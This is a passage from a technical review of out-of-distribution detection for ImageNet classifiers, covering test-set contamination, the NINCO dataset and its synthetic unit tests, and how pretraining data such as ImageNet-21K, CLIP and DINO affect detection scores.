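In Species, the contaminated fraction p is 0.57. Suppose a detector accepts contaminated images as often as ordinary ID images, so that a is 0.95. Even if it rejects every clean OOD image, so that c is 0, its measured FPR is 0.57 × 0.95, or about 54%.

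Contamination also makes detectors look more alike. If two detectors have false positive rates of 30% and 20% on clean images, and both accept 95% of contaminated images, their measured rates on Species are about 67% and 63%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 4.3 because only 43% of the images in Species are clean.

A better detector can even score worse than a weaker one if it is also better at recognising the ID objects. If the worse detector in this example accepted only 87% of the contaminated images instead of 95%, its measured FPR would fall by 0.57 × 8, or about 4.6 points, putting it slightly ahead. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat that isn't in ImageNet-1K, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognises the oranges, an ID class, confidently enough to accept the image. A weaker ResNet-50 mistakes the bat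 for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejects the image. Because the benchmark labels the image OOD, only the transformer's result counts as an error.

They also tested a vision transformer on the 400-image samples before and after removing the contaminated images. On Species, removing them lowered the FPR of MSP by 25.6 points and that of Mahalanobis distance by 33.2 points. On Places, the FPRs fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Removing the contaminated images therefore improved Mahalanobis distance relative to MSP by 7.6 points on Species and 6.7 points on Places. If both detectors accepted the contaminated Species images equally often, Mahalanobis distance would lead MSP by 13.3 points on the clean images but by only 5.7 points on the full sample.

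Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the comparison on eleven OOD sets with EVA02-L. For each set, they compared the full version with the cleaned part of the 400-image sample and reported the lowest FPR among their 21 detectors. The average across the sets fell from 22.6% on the full versions to 12.2% on the cleaned samples.

| OOD set | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% |
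| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| SSB-easy | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Places | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 4.3% |

The largest falls are on the three sets where more than half the images show ID objects. But the cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images, so a single figure could be off by about five points. After cleaning, a different detector is best on seven of the eleven sets, though some of those changes are probably due to chance.

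The full-set result for Species, 40.2%, is well below the 54% calculated above, so the assumed 95% acceptance rate for contaminated images is too high for this model. With the measured values, the formula gives an acceptance rate of at most about 59% on Species and 36% on Places. Many of the ID objects are probably small or partly hidden, so the detector misses them and rejects the image, which the benchmark counts as correct. Scores on contaminated sets therefore understate how well a detector handles real OOD images, and they also count some missed known objects as successes.

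Contamination seems to inflate the measured error rates of strong models more than those of weak ones. The ResNet-50 that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested has an average FPR of 56.7% across the eleven full sets and an FPR of 51.6% on the pooled cleaned images. For the stronger EVA02-L, the figures are 22.6% and 12.2%. The comparison is rough because pooling weights the sets differently from averaging, but cleaning removes almost half of EVA02-L's apparent errors and only about a tenth of ResNet-50's.

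Contamination can also make a set look harder than it is. On the full sets, SSB-easy appears harder than ImageNet-O, but the order reverses after cleaning. This matters for OpenOOD v1.5, which classed SSB-hard as near-OOD because detectors did poorly on it. Most of that difficulty appears to be real, since the cleaned sample still has an FPR of 24.0%, but some of it comes from ID objects in the images.

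The overlap can also be in the data used to fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a class counts as OOD at test time although its training images remain in the "normal" data that the detector learns from. This can invert the scores, so that images of the supposedly unknown class look more normal than the rest, whereas ID objects in the test images only add false positives.

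### NINCO and its unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues responded with NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a new test set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They took 35 classes from Species, 7 from a food dataset and 3 from Places. The rest came from new web searches and several object datasets, including ImageNet-21K, which supplied one class.

They built it in two stages. They first decided whether each candidate class was outside ImageNet-1K, using WordNet definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia. Then they inspected every image themselves rather than hiring annotators. Because 1,000 classes are hard to keep in mind, they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely ID classes next to each image. They removed an image if any part of an ID object was visible or if they couldn't tell. They also removed images that didn't show the OOD object at all, such as the photos of animal tracks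 that often appear on iNaturalist.

They interpret the class definitions strictly. An ImageNet-1K class can have several names, and an OOD image must not fit any of them. For example, one ID class has both the general name "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species. Photographs of Sumatran orangutans fit only the general name, but they still can't count as OOD. By contrast, the northern elephant seal is outside the class "sea lion" because it lacks external ears, among other differences.

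This strictness makes the labels defensible, but the test still includes some very fine distinctions. The best detector in the original study, Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, had an average FPR of 27.5% over the 64 classes. Its FPR was 98% for the Galápagos fur seal, which models confuse with sea lions, and 84% for donuts, which they confuse with bagels. A similar transformer with ImageNet-21K's classes labelled 92% of the fur seal images as fur seals, so it is possible to identify the animal from these images.

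Some detectors rank differently on NINCO than on the older sets. For the same transformer, Mahalanobis distance was the best method on NINCO, whereas ViM had been best on the older sets. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the ID data. On the cleaned samples of the older sets, ViM and Mahalanobis distance tied at an average FPR of 22.4%. Contamination explains only part of the change in ranking, because NINCO also has different classes.

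NINCO's choice of classes is a bigger limitation than its number of images. With 5,879 images, random variation adds little uncertainty to an overall rate. But most classes have 100 images or fewer, so the rate for a single class can easily be off by several points. Rates also vary widely between classes, with a standard deviation of about 29 points for the best detector, so a different 64 classes chosen the same way could shift the average by several points. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that their choice isn't random, since there is no list of everything a classifier might encounter to sample from. They recommend publishing results for each class as well as the average. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces an industrial image dataset, adds that NINCO gives researchers no explicit control over how finely the ID and OOD classes differ.

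Manual checking is also fallible. Rozumnyi and colleagues worked with a recent relabelling of the ImageNet-1K validation images, in which annotators had marked 474 images as showing no ImageNet-1K class. A second team re-examined those images using reverse image search, descriptions from a language model and examples of similar classes, and found a valid ID object in 197 of them (41.6%). NINCO was a separate project, but the result suggests that its manual checks may also have missed a few ID objects, especially those that the transformer didn't list.

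Alongside the photographs, Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 "unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images. Some are entirely black, white or grey, and others contain coloured stripes, random noise or the shuffled pixels of an ImageNet photograph. Any reasonable detector should reject them, and a failed camera could easily produce black images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues count these failures separately from the NINCO average so that good results on photographs can't hide them.

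Many detectors fail some of the 17 tests. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image as in-distribution, while MSP accepted none. Mahalanobis distance, its relative variant and ViM each failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 models. These methods were among the better ones on NINCO, although the results there also depended on the pretraining data. Mahalanobis distance passed all 17 tests on the transformer that led on NINCO, so failure depends on the combination of detector and network.

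### Should the main object decide?

The audit and NINCO both count an image as ID if any ID object is visible. One can object that whether an image is ID should depend on its main object. In the flying fox photograph, the oranges are only background. The answer "orange" doesn't help a user who wants to know what the picture shows, so on this view the vision transformer made a real error when it accepted the image.

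If an image's main object determines whether it is in-distribution, many images with incidental in-distribution objects are not contaminated, and the shares in the audit are too high. The shares would not fall to zero, because an image of a hayfield counts as hay under either rule. The audit doesn't report categorical and incidental cases separately, so we can't tell from its figures how far the shares would fall.

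A main-object rule is hard to apply because many scenes have no main object, and in a picture from the "striped" class the main object may well be the zebra. The detectors discussed so far give one score to the whole image, so a test that followed this rule would partly measure whether the network responds to the object the annotator considered important.

NINCO avoids the dispute by including only images without ID objects, which are OOD under both rules. It therefore doesn't test performance on photographs that mix known and unknown objects, which are common outside benchmarks.

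### Which test sets do recent papers use?

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use both cleaned and contaminated sets. *NegRefine* (2025), which proposes a detector for vision-language models, includes iNaturalist plants, OpenImage-O and NINCO among its test sets. It also follows Bitterwolf and colleagues' recommendation to use the 2,715 images left after the older sets were cleaned. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists NINCO and the manually curated ImageNet-OOD, but also ImageNet-O. Rozumnyi and colleagues report results on the eleven full sets alongside the cleaned ones. They also add a set of 655 images from the ImageNet-1K validation set that turned out to show none of the 1,000 classes. This set is much harder than NINCO. EVA02-L has an FPR of 65.0% on it, compared with 16.9% on NINCO.

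Some papers also still use Huang and Li's four sets, and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports an average AUROC of 97.43% on them, which is hard to reconcile with the audit. If contaminated images scored like ordinary ID images, a detector would rank them correctly only half the time, and its AUROC could not exceed 1 − p/2, where p is the share of contaminated images. The limit would be about 70% on Places, 87% on Textures and 99% on iNaturalist plants. The audit didn't cover SUN, the fourth set, but even a perfect score there would bring the average to at most 89%. A detector can exceed that limit only by scoring images with ID objects lower than ordinary ID images, so an average of 97% depends partly on treating pictures of hay, corn and seashores as unfamiliar.

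## Does pretraining on more data improve detection scores?

The vision transformer that did best on NINCO was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. In most comparisons across many public networks, such pretraining improves detection, but the size of the gain varies widely with the kind of pretraining, the detector and the OOD images.

### CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) reported a large early gain. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-100, and measured how well the networks rejected CIFAR-10 images. The best earlier AUROC on this pair was about 85%. The pair is difficult because the classes are close. For example, CIFAR-100 includes buses and pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 includes automobiles and trucks.

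| Backbone | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M R50x1 (convolutional) | 87.01% | 81.15% | 81.71% |
| BiT-M R101x3 (larger convolutional) | 91.55% | 83.69% | 90.10% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 (neither convolution nor attention) | 90.40% | 90.22% | 95.31% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 90.95% | 91.89% | 95.53% |
| R50 + ViT-B/16 (convolutional first stage) | 91.71% | 92.08% | 96.23% |

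For comparison, Fort and his co-authors reached about 96% when they did an easier version of the task themselves, in which they only had to spot the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K doesn't guarantee a high detection score, even on this dataset pair. All five networks were pretrained on it, yet their scores range from below the old record to 11 points above it. Classification accuracy doesn't explain the order either, since the larger BiT classifies slightly better than the ViT-B/16 but detects worse.

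Testing with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD also has a problem with overlap in the pretraining data. ImageNet-21K includes many classes from both datasets, so the backbone had learned from labelled pictures of cats, horses and trucks before it was tested on them as unknown classes. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this concern about the reverse test, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and Bitterwolf and colleagues repeat it. The ViT-B/16 reached 98.42% on that reverse test with Mahalanobis distance.

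Fort and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the transformer's features with one labelled image from each CIFAR-10 class, and the AUROC rose to 98.7%. Ten images per class raised it to 99.46%. One image isn't nearly enough to learn what a horse looks like, so the features must already have separated horses from the CIFAR-100 classes. This could be because the pretraining data included horses, or because the features work well for animals in general.

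Newer backbones leave little room for improvement on the reverse test, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) uses a frozen DINOv3-Huge, a large transformer pretrained without labels, and scores images by MSP. On this test, a linear probe had an FPR95 of 3.74%, and the paper's own last layer cut it to 1.63%. With CIFAR-100 as ID and house numbers from SVHN as OOD, the same two methods had FPR95s of 27.63% and 17.88%. The nominally far pair was thus much harder than the near pair on the same features, and changing only the last layer lowered its FPR95 by almost 10 points.

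### NINCO results by type of pretraining

NINCO allows a broader comparison because Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 ImageNet-1K classifiers on it, each with eleven detectors, along with two CLIP models used zero-shot (without fine-tuning). The table averages their published figures, each a mean over NINCO's 64 classes, by type of pretraining.

| Pretraining | Networks | ImageNet-1K accuracy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, best detector |
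|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ImageNet-1K | 12 | 77.7–85.1% | 69.8% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-21K | 9 | 82.3–86.7% | 56.4% | 40.2% |
| JFT-300M, a large Google image collection | 1 | 86.8% | 63.2% | 55.7% |
| CLIP | 2 | 86.2–86.6% | 63.4% | 51.4% |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-12K | 2 | 87.0–87.2% | 49.5% | 39.6% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 2 | 66.6–74.3% | – | 73.1% |

The last column shows each network's result with whichever detector did best on NINCO. These results are somewhat optimistic because a practitioner would have to choose a detector without seeing the OOD images.

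Seven architectures appear both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, and the pretrained version has a lower FPR95 in every pair, by 5.5 to 18.8 points with MSP and by 8.7 to 29.6 points with the best detector. The EfficientNetV2-M pair is the most informative because its two versions have almost the same accuracy, 85.6% and 85.1%. The pretrained version's FPR95 is still 14.6 points lower with MSP and 9.0 points lower with the best detector.

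More pretraining data doesn't always mean fewer detection errors. The JFT and CLIP networks were trained on hundreds of millions of images, and their classification accuracy is among the highest in the study. But the two CLIP networks fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1K do worse at detection than most of the ImageNet-21K group. Fine-tuning first on ImageNet-12K, a labelled subset of ImageNet-21K, lowers the CLIP networks' average detection error by about 12 points while raising accuracy by less than one. The benefit of extra data seems to depend a good deal on whether they are labelled ImageNet images.

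The choice of OOD sets also affects this comparison. With MSP, the CLIP-pretrained transformers were the strongest networks on the older, contaminated sets, but on NINCO a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K beat the better CLIP network by only 1.6 points.

### How fine-tuning can undo the benefit

The 26 classifiers differ in so many ways that the effect of pretraining is hard to isolate. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, reduced some of that variation by testing 296 vision transformers of similar size. Of these, 222 came from a study that pretrained networks on ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K under a grid of settings and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1K. The other 74 were CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, also with varied settings.

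Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K were the best detectors on both NINCO and the synthetic unit tests. With maximum logit, they had FPR95s of roughly 45% to 60% on NINCO and rejected almost every synthetic image. Mahalanobis distance did much better on NINCO, with FPR95s below 30% for the best networks, but many networks that scored well on NINCO this way accepted a large share of the synthetic black frames, stripes and noise.

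The weight decay used in pretraining and the learning rate used in fine-tuning account for most of these failures. Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, and the learning rate sets the size of each update. The table groups the 54 ViT-B/16 models with ImageNet-21K pretraining by these two settings. All figures are for Mahalanobis distance.

| Weight decay | Learning rate | Models | FPR95, NINCO | FPR95, unit tests |
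|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14 | 28.5–41.9% | 0–1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 14 | 30.9–47.2% | 27.5–83.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 13 | 29.6–51.1% | 0–57.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 31.6–52.3% | 32.1–77.7% |

The NINCO ranges overlap heavily, but the unit tests separate the models clearly. In one case, fine-tuning the same pretrained checkpoint gave a unit-test FPR95 of 0.0% at the lower rate and 48.1% at the higher one. The two resulting models barely differed in classification accuracy (84.5% and 83.9%) or NINCO score (31.9% and 34.1%), so someone who chose between them on either measure could easily miss the high unit-test FPR95.

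Müller and Hein suggest that stronger weight decay gives the feature space a helpful structure during pretraining and that gentle fine-tuning preserves it. This is a hypothesis, as they didn't measure the structure directly. They recommend taking ImageNet-21K checkpoints pretrained with larger weight decay, choosing among them by accuracy on the pretraining task, and fine-tuning with a small learning rate.

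Fine-tuning is still necessary. Before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the best ImageNet-21K backbone had an FPR95 of 38.6% on NINCO with Mahalanobis distance. Fine-tuning improved the NINCO result for every checkpoint. On the unit tests, the backbones did badly without fine-tuning, with FPR95s between 46% and almost 100%. A projection of the features in Fort and colleagues' CIFAR work also suggests that fine-tuning is needed. Their ImageNet-21K transformer already separated the classes before fine-tuning, but its Mahalanobis scores separated ID from OOD images well only afterwards.

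For the CLIP group, feature-based detectors commonly had FPR95s above 90% on NINCO, and maximum logit worked best. Müller and Hein point out that CLIP's training compares the directions of feature vectors, which probably makes Mahalanobis distance a poor fit for the features. Yet when Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two public CLIP networks fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis distance had FPR95s of 52.7% and 55.7%. Those networks took larger images and were fine-tuned with different recipes. The FPR95s above 90% therefore describe one family of CLIP models and may not hold for CLIP pretraining in general.

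### Zero-shot CLIP and difficulty set for each model

CLIP looks much better in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023). They compared 525 public ImageNet-1K classifiers and reported that the best zero-shot CLIP model beat 96% of the others at detection.

Their framework, which other papers call COOD, responds to a bias in ImageNet-O. Because that set favours images that fool a ResNet-50, the ResNet-50 came last of the 525 models on it. Galil and colleagues instead define difficulty separately for each model. They start with the ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K and remove broader and narrower versions of ID classes, duplicates, and objects that usually appear with an ID object, such as pool tables with pool balls. For each remaining class ȳ, they compute the average confidence κ that model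 f gives to 150 of its images:

$$s(\bar{y} \mid f, \kappa) = \frac{1}{150} \sum_{x \in \bar{y}} \kappa(x \mid f)$$

A high value means that the model tends to mistake the class for a known one. The framework sorts the classes by this value, slides a window of 1,000 classes along the list, and keeps eleven windows, from the easiest to the hardest. The test then uses 50 other images from each class. In the hardest window, every model performed close to chance. Some of that difficulty comes from real look-alikes, such as the viceroy butterfly, which every model labelled as a monarch more than half the time.

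With this method, one network's weaknesses don't determine which classes count as hard for every network, but two models at the same level can be tested on different classes. Suppose one model has false positive rates of 0%, 10%, 50% and 80% on four classes, and another has 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%. The first does much better at the lowest level, although its average is worse (35% against 27.5%).

Differences in difficulty are one likely reason for the disagreement about CLIP. Galil and colleagues describe its zero-shot detection as good at low difficulty levels, whereas NINCO uses the same classes for every model, many of them chosen because they were challenging.

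The detectors also differ. Galil and colleagues scored the ordinary classifiers mainly by softmax confidence (MSP), while the unfavourable result on NINCO comes from using the best detector for each network. The larger of the two CLIP models tested on NINCO had an FPR95 of 67.1%. Nine of the twelve networks trained only on ImageNet-1K did worse than this with MSP, but all twelve did better with their best detectors, at 53.7% to 64.1%. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore disappears if the comparison is limited to simple confidence scores. The smaller CLIP model, at 79.1%, did worse than all twelve networks whether they used MSP or their best detectors.

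Contamination may also have helped CLIP. More than a third of the audited COOD images show ID objects. These images lower the scores of networks that recognise such objects well, and zero-shot CLIP recognises ImageNet-1K classes less accurately than most of the classifiers it was compared with.

### From 54 models to DINOv3

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for a general relation between accuracy and detection across 54 ImageNet-1K classifiers. The classifiers covered nine types of architecture and six pretraining set-ups, including ImageNet-21K, CLIP and a billion Instagram images. All the tests used MSP as the detector and Textures and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD sets. ImageNet-OOD consists of ImageNet-21K images whose classes don't overlap with ImageNet-1K.

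On ImageNet-OOD, AUROC rose almost linearly with classifier accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, results varied more, and the pretraining data made a larger difference. The best vision transformers and ConvNeXts, which were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, scored well above other networks with nearly the same accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to overlap, since the OOD images also come from ImageNet-21K. This is plausible, but their analysis doesn't include a matched OOD set from outside ImageNet-21K. The same kind of pretraining also helped among models of nearly equal accuracy on NINCO, which takes only one class directly from ImageNet-21K.

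A second experiment tested how much scale can help, using twelve networks from a ResNet-18 to the giant version of DINOv2, whose pretraining set has 142 million images. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of maximum logit fell from 80.4% for a ResNet-50 to 44.8% for the giant DINOv2. To estimate how well the features could separate ID from OOD images, Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD features, which no real detector could do. Even with DINOv2, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier on the same features might do better. The best real detector still scored lower than the linear classifier.

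In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues put a linear probe on the frozen 7-billion-parameter version of DINOv3 and tested it on their 655 ImageNet-1K validation images without ID objects. These images were collected the same way as the ID images, so a detector can't use a difference in source to reject them. At the usual threshold, the detector accepted most of them, as did every other supervised network in the test. The best of 21 detectors beat the second best by only 2.8 points on DINOv3. The set is small and has an unusual origin, so the result may not generalize far, but it shows that a very large backbone doesn't make ImageNet-1K an easy ID dataset.

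*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about scale. It tests label-free detectors on frozen features, including features from three sizes of DINOv3 pretrained on the same dataset. Comparing these three sizes at least separates the effect of a larger network from the effect of more data, which most comparisons of public models don't do.

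### Three explanations for a gain

Nearly all of these studies use networks that other people trained for other purposes. Moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K pretraining adds images and classes and usually raises accuracy. Moving to CLIP also replaces class labels with captions and changes the training objective. The training recipe can affect detection as much as the data does. For example, two ViT-B networks tested on NINCO were both pretrained on ImageNet-21K and used the same image size. The one trained with the DeiT3 recipe was slightly more accurate (86.7% against 86.0%), but its best FPR95 was 47.7%, compared with 27.5% for the other. Galil and colleagues also found that knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, consistently improved detection over otherwise identical training.

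A higher score after pretraining could have three different causes, and they have different implications for a benchmark.

**Better classification.** A more accurate network is usually more confident on ID images, so fewer of them score as low as the OOD images. This fits the close relation between accuracy and MSP in several of the studies. But it can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining on more data still helps when EfficientNetV2-M networks of equal accuracy are compared. A BiT network with ImageNet-21K pretraining and 82.3% accuracy also had a lower best FPR95 on NINCO than all twelve networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone, some of which reached 85% accuracy.

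Fort and colleagues compared a ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels to one pretrained without labels, using DINO. They stopped fine-tuning the label-pretrained network early, at 88.71% accuracy on CIFAR-100, to match the DINO network's 88.95%. With Mahalanobis distance, the label-pretrained network scored 93.05% AUROC and the DINO network scored 88.78%. They attributed the difference to labels. However, they describe the DINO network as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, whereas Li and colleagues list a DINO ViT-B/16 as trained on ImageNet-1K. If both papers used the same public checkpoint, the two networks differed in their pretraining images as well as in the use of labels.

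**Better features in general.** A classifier learns only the distinctions that its task requires. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The dog features almost completely overlapped with the cat features, and Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance. Pretraining on many animals would probably teach the network to separate cats from dogs, and it might also help with an animal that was missing from the pretraining data. If this explanation is right, the gain is real and should carry over to new kinds of object.

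Pretraining on more data may raise detection scores by exposing the backbone to the test classes. For example, a backbone may separate dogs from cats because it learned from labelled dogs. The score would then be correct for dogs but overstate detection of objects the backbone has never seen. This could explain both the jump on ImageNet-OOD and the CIFAR results. However, exposure can't be sufficient for good detection. CLIP's 400 million web images almost certainly include many of NINCO's subjects, such as donuts, yet feature-based detectors still failed on many CLIP networks. The ImageNet-21K backbones also improved on NINCO after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, which contains none of NINCO's classes.

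Comparing models with the same accuracy can rule out the first explanation, but it can't separate the other two, because a backbone pretrained on images of dogs also tends to have better features for animals in general. Separating them requires knowing which OOD classes were in the pretraining data and comparing the gains on those classes with the gains on the rest. Bitterwolf and colleagues split NINCO's classes this way and saw no substantial difference.

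## What happens when the backbone has already seen the "unknown" classes?

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K exposes a backbone to giraffes, a class missing from ImageNet-1K. Researchers disagree about whether giraffes are still a fair out-of-distribution test for an ImageNet-1K classifier built on that backbone, partly because they want the test to measure different things.

### Is a familiar object still out-of-distribution?

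On one view, the task determines which classes count as unknown, even if the backbone saw them in pretraining. Yang and colleagues say that the meaning of "distribution" should depend on the target application, and Lu and colleagues define an OOD image as one outside the training categories. Pretraining is then part of the system, like the architecture, and a backbone that separates giraffes from zebras because it has seen both is a better component. Someone choosing a network for a wildlife camera would want benchmark scores to reflect that advantage.

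Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, tie the definition even more closely to the deployed system. For a classifier f and an image x with true class y, they set the correct decision z as follows:

$$z = \begin{cases} +1 \ (\text{accept}) & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 \ (\text{reject}) & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

The detector should reject whatever the classifier gets wrong. A giraffe always gets −1 because "giraffe" is not one of the classifier's classes. A zebra gets +1 if the classifier labels it correctly and −1 otherwise, whether the image is a photograph or a pencil drawing. Pretraining affects these labels only through the classifier's accuracy. For example, a CLIP backbone may help a classifier recognise more drawings, which the detector then has to accept.

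Under this definition, the best detector for new classes was not consistently the best for misclassified images, where plain MSP often beat newer methods. But new classes, such as the giraffe, still count as OOD, just as they do in an ordinary benchmark. This leaves open whether a detector that scores well on giraffes would also score well on objects the backbone has never seen.

The other side of the dispute is concerned about that prediction. If a benchmark is meant to show that a network can detect novelty, its unknown classes should be new to the whole network, not only to the last layer. Wang and colleagues describe detecting semantic shift as flagging when p_test(Y) differs from p_train(Y), where Y is the class. For a pretrained network, p_train could refer to the ID dataset or the pretraining data.

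A benchmark can give a misleading error rate if its share of unknown objects that the backbone saw in pretraining differs from the share in deployment. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 20% of the unknown objects its backbone has seen and 50% of those it hasn't. If the backbone has seen every unknown object in the benchmark, the measured error rate is 20%. If 30% of the unknown objects in deployment are new to the backbone, the actual rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50%, or 29%. The share of new objects may be close to zero for a photo-sharing site and close to one for a factory that inspects parts nobody has photographed before.

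This example assumes that exposure makes detection easier, which is the usual reason for worrying that scores are inflated. In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) consider whether it could make detection harder. Pretraining sets come increasingly from the web, so a web application will often receive images like those its backbone trained on, and a malicious user could submit them on purpose. Miyai, Yu and colleagues call such images PT-OOD ("pre-trained OOD") and ask whether a network can still reject them.

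### What "unseen" can mean for a web-trained model

When the pretraining data is labelled, researchers can at least compare lists of classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every NINCO class against the 21,843 classes of ImageNet-21K, with the help of a classifier for those classes. Even a careful comparison can't rule out exposure, because an object with no class of its own can still appear in the background of thousands of images.

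Web-scale data are harder to check. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, and JFT-300M is internal to Google, so outsiders can't search either set. LAION-2B, which was used to train some versions of the open-source OpenCLIP, has been public. Searching its captions can confirm that it contains a class, such as giraffes, but can't rule a class out, because captions omit much of what is in the pictures. Searching the images themselves requires a model that recognises the class, and that model will make mistakes.

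Calling a test class "unseen" can therefore mean several things. It may mean only that the test photographs are new, which is true of any properly separated test set. It may also mean that no label or caption named the class, or that no training image showed the object. The strictest meaning also excludes closely related classes, since a network trained on bagels has learned a good deal about donuts. Exposure also varies in amount, and a backbone probably learns less from ten pictures of an object than from ten thousand.

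Miyai and colleagues assume that most natural photographs could count as familiar for CLIP. That is reasonable, but it leaves almost no ordinary photographs to use as unfamiliar examples. The clearest exceptions are photographs of objects that didn't exist when its training data were collected, though even these objects usually resemble older ones.

### Familiar images and linear probes

Miyai and colleagues ran their main experiments on backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1K, because few self-supervised networks (pretrained without labels) were available for larger datasets. They trained linear probes, which leave the backbone frozen, on each of four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (everyday objects), and Food-101 (dishes).

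The backbones were a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, each pretrained in several ways. The supervised versions were trained to predict ImageNet's labels. The others were trained on the same images without labels, roughly speaking to produce matching features for altered copies of one image. The self-supervised methods were BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2 for the ResNet-50, and iBOT and DINO for the ViT-S.

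Miyai and colleagues drew the familiar OOD images from two groups of ImageNet-1K classes, ImageNet-30 and ImageNet-20-O. They used ImageNet's validation and test images, so the backbones had seen the classes but not the photographs. They removed classes and images that overlapped with each ID dataset. The unfamiliar OOD images came from the scene datasets LSUN and iSUN, and from whichever CIFAR dataset was not serving as ID.

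The table gives AUROC for MSP with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset.

| Backbone and pretraining | ID accuracy | iSUN (unfamiliar) | CIFAR-10 (unfamiliar) | ImageNet-30 (familiar) | ImageNet-20-O (familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 73.77% | 73.77% | 73.88% | 79.98% | 81.42% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 76.54% | 74.14% | 72.87% | 72.50% | 76.72% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 76.33% | 74.22% | 73.28% | 71.67% | 71.72% |
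| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.91% | 68.01% | 69.22% | 49.23% | 53.85% |
| ViT-S, supervised | 75.73% | 75.20% | 75.68% | 89.54% | 90.78% |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 78.45% | 78.83% | 74.42% | 55.51% | 62.42% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 76.49% | 78.24% | 73.29% | 56.62% | 63.97% |

The DINO transformer classifies CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than the supervised one and does 3 points better on iSUN, but it does 33 points worse on ImageNet-30. The supervised transformer does 14 points better on ImageNet-30 than on iSUN, while DINO does almost 22 points worse.

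With CIFAR-10 as ID, the pattern is the same but the gaps are smaller. On ImageNet-30, the supervised ViT-S scored 98.16% and DINO scored 80.00%. With Food-101 as ID, MoCo v2 trailed the supervised ResNet-50 by 8 points on iSUN and by 25 on ImageNet-30. With Caltech-101 as ID, it trailed by 3 points on iSUN and by 12 on ImageNet-20-O, the familiar set in that comparison.

Other detectors that use the last layer didn't remove the problem. For MoCo v2 with CIFAR-100 as ID, maximum logit scored 35.80% on ImageNet-30, so it usually rated ImageNet images as more in-distribution than real CIFAR-100 images. DICE, which ignores the less important connections in the last layer, raised SwAV's score from 71.67% to 96.70% but brought MoCo v2 only to 63.65%. Replacing the linear classifier with a three-layer one made little difference for either network.

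### Why labels might matter

Miyai and colleagues attribute the gap to how easily a linear boundary can separate the familiar OOD classes from other images. Supervised pretraining pulls images of the same class together in feature space, so ImageNet's strawberry images form a tight cluster. When a new last layer is trained on the CIFAR-100 classes, that cluster tends to stay outside the regions the layer assigns to those classes. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't force images of the same class together, so the strawberry images are more scattered, and the new layer assigns some of them to a CIFAR-100 class with high confidence.

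This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is indirect. Miyai and colleagues illustrate it with a drawing of the decision boundaries instead of measuring the clusters. A direct test would measure how tightly each backbone groups the ImageNet-30 classes, then check whether tighter groups are easier to reject.

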